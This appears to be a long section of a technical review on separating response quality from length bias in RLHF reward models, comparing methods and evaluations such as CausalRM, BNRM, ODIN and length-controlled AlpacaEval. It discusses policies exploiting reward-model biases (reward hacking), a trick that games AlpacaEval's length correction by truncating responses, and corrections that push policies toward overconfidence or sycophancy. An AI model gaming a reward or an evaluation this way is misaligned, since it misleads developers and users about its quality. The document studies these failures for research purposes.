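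The flattery test uses the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which also appeared in the earlier tests of RRM. The phrase is a stock opening that expresses no agreement with the user's beliefs, though Yang and colleagues call it sycophantic. In the training data, they added it to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer predicted the better response. The table gives the resulting accuracy and, where Yang and colleagues report it, the change from the same method trained on unaltered data.

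| Reward model | HH | Other dialogue datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

This is a strong result, since CausalRM had no information about which phrase to ignore. It is also hard to explain from CausalRM's training method.

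### What keeps length out of the causal part?

The adversary keeps information that predicts the annotators' choices out of the non-causal part, z_nc, but nothing keeps spurious information out of the causal part, z_c, which determines the reward. If length predicts the choices, storing it in z_nc raises the total loss by helping the adversary, while storing it in z_c lowers the loss by helping the reward head. Both terms therefore favor storing length in z_c.

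The KL penalty on information in z_c could discourage this, but it is very small. If length were the only clue and the longer response won 66% of the time, using it would lower the preference loss by 0.052 per pair, from 0.693 to 0.641. If storing the length took 2 nats (about 3 bits) per response, the KL term, with a weight of 0.001, would add only 0.004 per pair, so the reduction in preference loss would be 13 times the penalty. The reduction would be smaller if other features already predicted the same choices.

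The stock phrase should be an even more useful predictor of which response was chosen. If Yang and colleagues added it to chosen and rejected responses independently, exactly one response has it in 68% of training pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it is the chosen one. A model that picked the response with the phrase and otherwise guessed would be correct on 80% of the training pairs, while CausalRM's accuracy on unaltered HH test data is only 72.3%. The training loss should therefore favor encoding the phrase in z_c, yet the phrase has little effect on CausalRM in the test.

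In Yang and colleagues' ablations, removing the penalty on information in z_c lowered accuracy on the altered HH data by only 0.5 points. Removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3 points, and removing the penalty on information in z_nc lowered it by 6.7, even though the reward head does not use z_nc. The adversary and the z_nc penalty must therefore work indirectly, most likely through the backbone, which supplies both parts. The reversed gradient may train the backbone to suppress the phrase in h, which would also hide it from the causal part. But the same pressure would apply to any real sign of quality that the adversary could detect easily, so it isn't a reliable way to separate the phrase from quality.

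### BNRM: a small set of positive factors

Duan and colleagues' Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) also works without named features. It describes each response by a list of factor strengths θ and gives each factor a weight Φ that is the same for all responses. The reward is the sum of strengths times weights:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

No strength or weight can be negative, so factors cannot cancel each other out. The model represents both as random variables, with a prior that most are close to zero. Training then has to fit the annotators' choices with a few active factors per response and a few important factors overall. A developer can inspect those factors afterward, and Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the ones with the largest weights.

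This sparsity suppresses factors that add little to the model's predictions. Length often adds a lot, so sparsity may not suppress spurious features as Duan and colleagues expect. On the hard split of RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. But BNRM's accuracy on the easy split was 82.9%, 6.5 points above the ordinary model's, while its overall average implies a gain of less than three points on the hard split, to about 36%. The gap between easy and hard therefore widened from 43 points to about 47. By this measure, BNRM depends on style at least as much as the ordinary model does.

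The policy results are also uneven. After PPO with BNRM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two of the benchmarks account for nearly all of the gain. A second policy's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%. The paper lists larger gains, of 12.2 and 6.6 points, because the averages it gives for the starting models are lower than the averages of their individual scores. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, two human experts preferred the BNRM policy 51% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 31% of the time.

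### Why the data cannot determine the split

The difficulty with CausalRM and BNRM is one case of a general problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies models meant to recover the separate factors behind a set of observations, such as the shape and position of an object in an image. It proves that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data, because any set of independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that fit the observations equally well.

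A simple case shows why. Suppose each response has a quality q and a length ℓ, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Now define

u = (q + ℓ)/√2 and v = (q − ℓ)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same normal distributions as q and ℓ. A model that used u and v to describe responses would fit a collection of texts just as well as one that used q and ℓ. But raising quality alone would change both u and v, so neither represents quality or length by itself.

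Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. They note that real data may still have structure that a method with the right assumptions could use.

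Reward models have more to work with than Locatello and colleagues' models, because they also learn from annotators' choices. This helps only if the choices don't depend on the spurious feature. Suppose annotators' choices follow q + 0.5ℓ. CausalRM could then use

z_c = q + 0.5ℓ and z_nc = 0.5q − ℓ

The causal part predicts the choices as well as possible. The non-causal part is independent of it, so the adversary can do no better than chance. The decoder can recover both q and ℓ from the two parts. This solution satisfies the preference, adversary and reconstruction terms, yet the reward still rises by half a point for each standard deviation of length. The labels show what annotators respond to, which is different from what makes a response better.

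### What a guarantee requires

A factor is identifiable if the data and a set of assumptions determine it, at least up to a reversible change of units or coordinates. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (October 2025) proves that the non-spurious factors are identifiable in two situations.

In one case, the developer can observe a stand-in for the spurious feature, such as response length. The proof assumes that a reversible process generates the text from spurious and non-spurious factors, and that the non-spurious factors are independent of the stand-in. It also assumes that the probability of any event involving the spurious factors differs between at least two values of the stand-in. In the example with q and ℓ, requiring the causal part to be independent of length rules out q + 0.5ℓ and leaves q.

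This guarantee depends on treating everything related to length as spurious, including useful facts that make an answer longer. The proof shows that the method can find the factors unrelated to length, but not that those are the factors a developer wants.

The paper uses this result to build a method called CARD, which first learns both sets of factors and then trains a reward model on the non-spurious set. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often in training than in the test data. CARD's worst accuracy across the test conditions was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second test, on shoe reviews, positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size during training. CARD's worst accuracy there was 60%, compared with 34% for the penalty and 31% for the ordinary model. CARD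 was more robust in both tests, but the models were small, and random scoring gets about 49% on both.

In the other situation, the developer has no stand-in but has choices from several annotators. If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and the weights and factors vary enough, the developer can provably recover the factors that all annotators use. These are the non-spurious ones if every annotator uses all of the non-spurious factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator.

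That last condition is hard to meet for length, because at least one annotator has to be indifferent to it. If one annotator's choices follow q + 0.5ℓ and another's follow q alone, the only factor they share is quality. But if the other annotator's choices follow q + 0.1ℓ, they share both factors, and the theorem does not separate quality from length. Differences in how much annotators like long answers, which Fradkin and colleagues found among users, are therefore not enough. The developer also needs to know who made each choice. The paper does not test this version.

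Yang and colleagues offer a guarantee for CausalRM too. It assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and that the causal part has the same distribution in all of them. If responses were longer in one environment than in another but equally good, a causal part that contained length would be distributed differently in the two, violating the assumption. The theorem also assumes that spurious features have no effect on the reward behind the labels once the causal factors are known, which is false when annotators favor length for its own sake.

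CausalRM's training loss does not use environments or compare distributions between them, so nothing in training makes the causal part meet the theorem's main condition. A developer could add such a comparison by collecting sets of responses that differ only in length and penalizing any difference in z_c between them. But the developer would have to choose length as the feature to vary, so CausalRM would depend on a named feature after all.

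## Training a policy on the quality reward and judging the result

Accuracy on fixed response pairs is a poor guide to policy results, as seen with the length-balanced reward models, so developers have to test a separated reward by training a policy on it. Length can also bias the judging of that policy. Suppose a policy trained on an ordinary reward averages 260 tokens per response and one trained on a quality reward averages 205. If the judge favors long responses, the raw win rate partly reflects that preference. Researchers correct for this by comparing policies of equal average length or by estimating the judge's preference for length and removing its effect from the win rate.

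### Comparing policies at equal length

*ODIN* takes the first approach. Chen and colleagues train many policies with different settings and plot each one's score against its average response length. The Pareto front consists of the policies for which no other policy is both shorter and higher-scoring. Suppose three policies average 220, 240 and 250 tokens and score 55, 60 and 58. The third is not on the front, because the second is shorter and scores higher. If one method's front lies above another's, the first method scores higher at the same length.

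The score comes from comparisons with the SFT model's responses to 300 open-ended prompts:

Win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

The win score is 60 for 40% wins, 30% ties and 30% losses. Counting ties as half a win would give 55, so the win score is always twice as far from 50 as that measure. GPT-4 rates both responses from 1 to 10, once in each order, and a response wins if it scores higher in at least one order and no lower in the other. GPT-4 is instructed to consider the "level of details", which encourages it to prefer longer responses and makes the comparison at equal length more important.

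A front consists of the best of many noisy scores, so chance raises it, and more so with more runs. If wins, ties and losses are equally common, a score from 300 prompts has a standard error of almost 5 points, although policies tested on the same prompts share some of that error. Average length also doesn't show how length varies between questions. A policy that writes 100 tokens for easy questions and 340 for hard ones could have the same average as one that always writes 220.

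### The regression behind length-controlled win rates

Training dozens of policies is expensive, and most researchers instead report a length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval. This benchmark has 805 instructions, and for each one a judge model estimates the probability that a policy's response is better than a baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

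log-odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γₓ

- θ is the policy's general advantage over the baseline.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference.
- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ measures how much the policy's advantage depends on it.

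The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term. It is the average of σ(θ + ψ · γₓ) over the instructions.

Suppose θ is −0.4 and φ is 1, and ignore difficulty. If the policy's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the policy wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, it wins 40%. A second standard deviation of length adds only 0.20 to the log-odds because the tanh function levels off.

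Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty values once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other parameters separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change earlier results. To test the correction, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the results for three of these models, with the raw win rate first in each cell and the length-controlled win rate second.

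| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4%, 21.6% | 15.8%, 30.2% | 23.2%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |

The correction removes much of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo, but the other two models still score about 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out useful information. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may themselves prefer longer answers, so the higher correlation is better evidence of agreement with people than of freedom from length bias.

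Dubois and colleagues point out that other features can go into the same regression. Arena's style control does this with human votes, adding differences in length and in Markdown features, such as headers, lists and bold text, to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the language models. The ranking then uses only each model's strength. Style control estimates one set of style effects for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. Sharing the estimates makes them more stable, but it assumes that style helps every model equally.

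### Where length control fails

The regression can separate quality from length only if the length difference between the policy's responses and the baseline's varies. Suppose all of a policy's responses are far longer than the baseline's. The tanh term is then close to 1 for every instruction, and the data determine only the sum θ + φ. Setting θ to −0.4 and φ to 1 fits as well as setting θ to 0.6 and φ to 0, but the length-controlled win rate is 40% with the first setting and 65% with the second. The same ambiguity makes it impossible to divide a reward into quality and length using preference pairs.

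*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) identifies this weakness and notes that AlpacaEval does not check for it. The paper says the weakness may have distorted some of its own win rates, and suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its unprompted answers vary too little in length.

Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the correction. A developer could cut most responses to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When this was done to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ, now part of the method, reduces the latter to 12.2%. But the penalty also makes the regression estimate a smaller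 length effect when the data are ambiguous, so it may correct too little for a policy that is always verbose.

Ordinary changes in length also affect the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits, changing only the limit in the prompt. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, compared with 26.5% without a limit and 22.9% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Part of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because very tight limits force a model to drop useful content. Even so, a difference of a few points between two policies whose responses differ in length is weak evidence that one reward model is better.

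One proposed evaluation puts a word limit in every prompt and counts any response that exceeds it as a loss. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. This makes clear how long an answer may be, but it measures whether the model follows the limit as well as the quality of its answer. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts. A Llama-2-70B policy trained with R-DPO exceeded it 45.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for ordinary DPO. R-DPO's penalty made responses shorter overall but didn't teach the policy to meet a particular limit.

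Hu and colleagues match lengths directly instead of using the regression. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers in several length ranges and compares each response with a reference in the same range. Like the regression, this method gives no credit for choosing a better length.

Which method wins can depend on the measure. In PPO experiments by Li and colleagues, the policy trained with their own reward model had the best length-controlled win rate, but a policy trained with a competing reward model had a higher raw win rate.

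### ODIN's policy experiments

Chen and colleagues used PPO and ReMax to train policies from Vicuna-7B on 7,494 OpenAssistant prompts. The reward for each response was the quality head's score minus the KL penalty. ReMax has no value function. It samples a response to each prompt, generates a second by always picking the most probable next token, and subtracts the second response's reward from the first's. If the rewards are 1.5 and 1.2, the policy learns from the difference of 0.3. Because both responses answer the same prompt, reward offsets between prompts cancel, as they do in GRPO.

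An ordinary reward model may do better with careful tuning, so Chen and colleagues first searched for settings that limit verbosity. Their PPO grid covered the learning rate, the KL weight β, the range to which PPO clips probability ratios, a cap on the reward, and the number of responses sampled before each round of updates. The grid had 324 combinations, but they did not finish all the runs with the smallest β. One run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

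The search produced no simple rule. A larger β limited the growth in length but also kept the policy close to the SFT model and lowered its win score. A tighter clipping range raised the front by about 2.5 points, but the pattern became irregular when the reward was also capped. The cap sets any reward above c to c and any below −c to −c, so a policy gains nothing by pushing its score past c. A well-chosen cap helped, but a cap of 1 kept ReMax from learning effectively. Reusing more responses from an older version of the policy tended to make responses longer, though it might have been expected to slow reward hacking.

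They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty per token, testing four values for PPO and six for ReMax. This raised the front for both algorithms, but less than ODIN did.

The main comparison was between ODIN and the best of all these ordinary runs, including those with a reward cap or a length penalty. With both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's front was higher at every length from 210 tokens up. The SFT model averages 220 tokens, and Chen and colleagues suggest that responses below 210 may be worse anyway. Adding the orthogonality loss to the correlation loss raised ODIN's front further.

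The baselines had the larger search, so luck in picking the best runs probably favored them, which makes ODIN's lead more convincing. But some of the policies on ODIN's higher front still averaged 260 tokens, 18% more than the SFT model. That would fit with the quality head's remaining preference for longer responses.

### The human study and the benchmarks

Eight college students then compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward plus a length penalty. Chen and colleagues chose policies of similar average length from each method's Pareto front, in three groups near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students compared responses to 60 prompts in each group, and each comparison received at least three ratings. The guidelines favored relevant, clear and brief responses.

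The students preferred ODIN's policies in every group, and by a wider margin in the groups with longer responses. This may be because a policy whose responses are about as long as the SFT model's has exploited the length bias very little, so removing the bias changes little. With 60 prompts, the difference between the win and loss rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the trend across groups is less certain than the overall preference.

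Lamparth and colleagues point out two gaps in this evidence. The main scores compare each policy with the SFT model, not ODIN's policy with the ordinary one. The only direct comparison is with the length-penalized policies, so no test directly compares ODIN's policy with one trained on the uncorrected reward. That comparison would help measure how much separating length from quality contributes, but it matters less to a developer choosing a method, since the length penalty was the stronger alternative in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

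Scores on standard benchmarks hardly moved. On MMLU (general knowledge), DROP (reading comprehension) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), all three ODIN policies tested stayed within 0.2 points of the SFT model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the ODIN policies gained about 2 points, while policies trained on the ordinary reward gained about 1. That difference equals six to eight of the benchmark's 817 questions.

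Chen and colleagues write that ODIN did better than the ordinary reward at every length, but the policy trained on the ordinary reward scored higher on MMLU and BBH at 260 tokens. They expected little change on these benchmarks because the preference data don't teach the skills being tested. The benchmark results are therefore evidence that ODIN does no harm, but not that it improves responses.

### A retest on WebGPT

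Bu and colleagues included ODIN when they tested their own method, ALBM, with PPO. They trained the reward models on WebGPT and used GPT-4o to compare each policy with the one trained on an ordinary reward, whose responses averaged 261 tokens. They did not adjust the comparisons for length.

| Policy | Tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
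| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that ODIN did worse than the ordinary reward. But the deficit is only 3 points, with a standard error of about 8 if the test used 100 prompts, as the percentages suggest. ODIN's responses were also 21% shorter, which a judge that favors length would penalize.

The row for the SFT model makes ODIN look even better. Against the same opponent, the SFT model lost by 34 points and ODIN by 3, although ODIN's responses were only 8 tokens longer on average. Neither chance nor the extra length is likely to explain a 31-point difference. Training on the quality head therefore seems to have improved the responses at almost the same length, as Chen and colleagues claim.

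ODIN lost 40% to 26% on prompts where annotators had chosen the longer response and won 30% to 22% where they had chosen the shorter one. This may indicate overcorrection, but with about 50 prompts in each group, neither difference is reliable.

### A retest on a smaller model

Kim and colleagues report much worse results for ODIN. They built their own version on OpenLLaMA-3B and used it as a baseline for their method of training on edited responses. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over three runs, with the range of the length-controlled rates. AlpacaEval measures length in characters.

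| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 16.97% (13.42–21.07) | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 18.97% (16.90–20.31) | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.19% (11.90–12.47) | 11.34% | 1,026 |

ODIN scored below the SFT model it started from. Kim and colleagues repeated the evaluation against two newer Llama models, and ODIN scored below the SFT model both times. But the SFT model's length-controlled win rates vary by almost 8 points between runs, and its worst run is only one point above ODIN's best. The gap is clearer in the raw win rates, where ODIN's is less than half the SFT model's.

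PPO with the ordinary reward did not make responses longer here. They averaged 2,061 characters before training and 2,048 after. The policy did not exploit any length bias in that reward model, so ODIN had no increase in length to prevent. Short responses do not explain ODIN's low score, because Kim and colleagues' own policies produced responses that were about as short and scored much better.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out a failed re-implementation of ODIN. The training details give this possibility some support. Kim and colleagues trained ODIN's policy with different PPO software from the other policies. Their text gives a maximum response length of 128 tokens and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but their list of settings gives 1,024 tokens and 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the limit was 128 tokens, the reward model would often have scored incomplete responses. Any of these problems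 could make a policy worse even if ODIN's loss is sound.

The reward model's accuracy isn't enough to judge the policy trained on it. ODIN's reward model did no better than guessing on RewardBench (49.6% of pairs correct), but the same was true of the reward models that produced Kim and colleagues' best policies.

### Why the three results differ

The three tests measured different things:

| Test | Starting model | Treatment of length | Result for ODIN |
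|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Best policies at equal average length | Better from 210 tokens upward |
| Bu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Same training step, no adjustment | About even, with 21% fewer tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | Length-controlled win rate | Worse than the SFT model |

Much of the gap between Chen and colleagues' result and Bu and colleagues' could come from differences in how they chose which policies to compare. Comparing policies at the same training step shows what a developer gets from one fixed recipe, while comparing fronts shows what each reward can achieve after extensive tuning. The two results are compatible, because a policy can be ahead at equal length but only tie with a longer opponent. An earlier checkpoint of Bu and colleagues' ordinary policy, taken when its responses still averaged about 206 tokens, would have allowed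 a more direct comparison.

The preference data may also matter. On OpenAssistant, ODIN's quality head scored the longer response higher more often than annotators preferred it (73% to 66%). On WebGPT, it did so less often (48% to 55.7%) and lost accuracy. The same loss function left too much preference for length on OpenAssistant and possibly removed too much on WebGPT. Bu and colleagues therefore trained their policy with a less accurate reward model than other data might have produced.

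Neither explanation fits Kim and colleagues' result. Their measure already adjusts for length, and a weak reward signal alone should leave a policy near its starting point because of the KL penalty. A policy that falls well below its starting point has usually learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, or its training has gone wrong. The retest can't show which happened without a version of ODIN that first reproduces the original result on Vicuna-7B.

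Zhao and colleagues got results closer to the original with Qwen2.5-7B, though they didn't use PPO. ODIN beat the ordinary reward model by 3.1 points with best-of-8 and by 0.3 points with DPO. Gaps this small are weak evidence, since the results for a single model range from 23% to 29%.

The evidence suggests a modest improvement at equal length on 7-billion-parameter models. A stronger test would compare ODIN's policies directly with ordinary ones at several matched lengths and repeat the training with different random seeds.

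### Length control in released models

Public documents about released models contain few details on training with a separate quality reward. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* notes that the developers of many popular models have not published their fine-tuning data or described its exact makeup. MiniMax's report on its M1 model is one of the more specific accounts. It describes monitoring response length during training and recalibrating the reward model whenever responses started to lengthen, but it does not describe a reward with separate parts for length and quality.

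Some developers also control length after training. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3, the text that the model received before each conversation, instructed it to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex, open-ended questions. In 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reported that no systematic evaluation of such prompts was known.

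## When removing one bias shifts pressure to another

Tests of a length correction usually measure response length and a quality score. A policy can do well on both and still change in a way the developer did not measure, such as how certain it sounds. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias in a reward can push the policy toward another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out. When they trained policies with a length penalty, the strongest penalty made the policy much less accurate on factual questions.

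### How a length correction can make a policy more confident

Substitution requires that a reward model have at least two biases and that the features involved be linked. Length and confidence are a plausible pair. Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add hedges and qualifications. Reward models tend to favor confident wording, as Fein and colleagues found when they put a hedge before correct answers.

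Suppose a policy is unsure of an answer and can either hedge or state it flatly. The reward model adds 0.01 per token for length and 0.2 for a confident tone:

| Answer | Tokens | Length part | Confidence part | Full reward | Without the length part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Confident | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If both answers are equally likely under the SFT model and β is 0.1, the optimal policy hedges 73% of the time under the full reward and 12% of the time without the length part. The reward for confidence was 0.2 in both cases, but the length bonus had been offsetting it because hedged answers are longer.

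The same thing can happen with any feature linked to length. Weak optimization changes a feature's average by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing a length bonus of *a* per token changes another feature's average by about −*a*/β times that feature's covariance with length, which makes features of short responses more common and features of long responses rarer.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The responses were to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong, and whom Reddit users had judged to be so. Responses that a language model judged to side with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the post and the model that wrote the response (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A correction that favors short responses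 might therefore make a policy more sycophantic.

The link depends on how one measures sycophancy, though. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the poster, that verdict wasn't reliably associated with length. Lamparth and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that the link reversed when human and language model judges disagreed, but the current version of the paper doesn't repeat this.

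### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes by comparing two policies that start from the same SFT model and use the same β. The first trains on the original reward and the second on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether the second policy has higher true quality, and whether it differs on average from the first in any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

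| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Success with a side effect is the easiest outcome to mistake for plain success, because a test of overall quality registers only the improvement.

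The last label can be misleading. A correction that halved the length of responses and changed nothing else, including their true quality, would count as having no effect, even though a developer who wanted shorter responses would call it a success.

### Why a fixed set of responses can't tell them apart

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test a reward model on existing responses, but a policy's training depends on the responses it produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting policy. Every test on the fixed responses gives the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

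The proof uses a reward that adds up three features. The first two are spurious, and the third is true quality. Calling the first two length and confidence makes the example easier to follow:

reward = length + confidence + quality

In the fixed test set, length, confidence and quality are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression on this set correctly estimates that the reward rises by 1 for each unit of length. The correction subtracts the length term, leaving confidence + quality.

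The four starting policies also produce features with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but they differ in how length correlates with the other two features. The covariance rule is exact because the features are normally distributed and the reward is a simple sum. The table uses β = 1, so each feature's average after training equals its covariance with the reward. The table lists the averages for the original reward first, then for the corrected one.

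| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence, with quality | Confidence: original, corrected | Quality: original, corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success |
| B | +0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | Success with a side effect |
| C | +0.5, +0.25 | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.25, 1.0 | Substitution |
| D | 0, +0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 | Overcorrection |

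For policy C, quality has a covariance of 0.25 with length, 0 with confidence and 1 with itself, so training on the original reward raises average quality to 1.25. The correction removes the length part of the reward and the 0.25 it contributed. For policy A, longer responses tend to be worse, so removing the reward for length improves quality.

In all four cases, a tester who has only the fixed set sees the same responses, the same scores before and after, and the same true quality. Any statistic computed from them, such as accuracy or correlation with length, must therefore be the same.

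The name "substitution" fits one detail of the example poorly. For policies B and C, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0 after the correction, so the policy exploits the second bias less than before. The definition covers a change in either direction, and the theorem doesn't depend on which one occurs. If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 instead of +0.5, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and the quality figures stay the same. A negative correlation is also more realistic if models write more when they are unsure.

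The theorem shows that fixed tests can't determine the outcome of training in general, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. The theorem also assumes that the test set differs from the starting policy's own responses. A developer can sample responses from the starting policy and weight each by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would produce. This works poorly if training favors responses that the starting policy rarely generates, which is when reward hacking is most worrying.

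### What evidence is enough

A companion theorem shows that a developer can classify the outcome by measuring, for each of the two trained policies, the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because these averages define the outcomes. The theorem also covers R-DPO and other methods that change the DPO loss, because the classification depends only on the two finished policies.

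The inputs are harder to get, because true quality needs a stand-in, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, and the list of features has to include the one that changed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that tested 17 candidate features on a recent reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. The reward model favored ten features that a language model judge counted against a response, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from named officials. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would not notice that a policy had started inventing quotations.

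When quality falls, partial corrections can show why. For policy D, removing a fraction *c* of the length bonus gives an average quality of 1.5 − 0.5*c*. Every partial correction is therefore worse than none, which means the length bonus was helping the policy produce better responses. If removing half the bonus raised quality and removing all of it lowered quality, the full correction removed too much of the bonus.

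The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer uses to estimate the bias. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that was a curved function of one spurious feature, and estimated the bias by fitting a straight line. The estimated slope was +1.0 when the responses averaged 0 on the feature and −1.4 when they averaged −1.5. With the same reward and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate lowered true quality by 0.10, while subtracting the second raised it by 0.14. Length effects in real reward models can be curved too, so an estimate from short answers may be wrong for long ones.

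### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

To test for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They changed the reward to

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · tokens / 100

with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each value. Training took 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with β at 0.02, four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

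They then tested the policies on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On TriviaQA, the policy had to answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right. To measure sycophancy, they checked how often the policy switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user pushed back. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

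| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

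Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, responses became 34 tokens shorter, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4 points. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

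Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence taking over from length. The result meets their definition because quality fell and another spurious feature changed, but it's weaker evidence for the mechanism they propose. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The small rise in confidence doesn't explain why the policy got so many more answers wrong.

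The researchers also did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the policy's more confident responses. They suggest testing this by comparing scores with stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, while adjusting for length.

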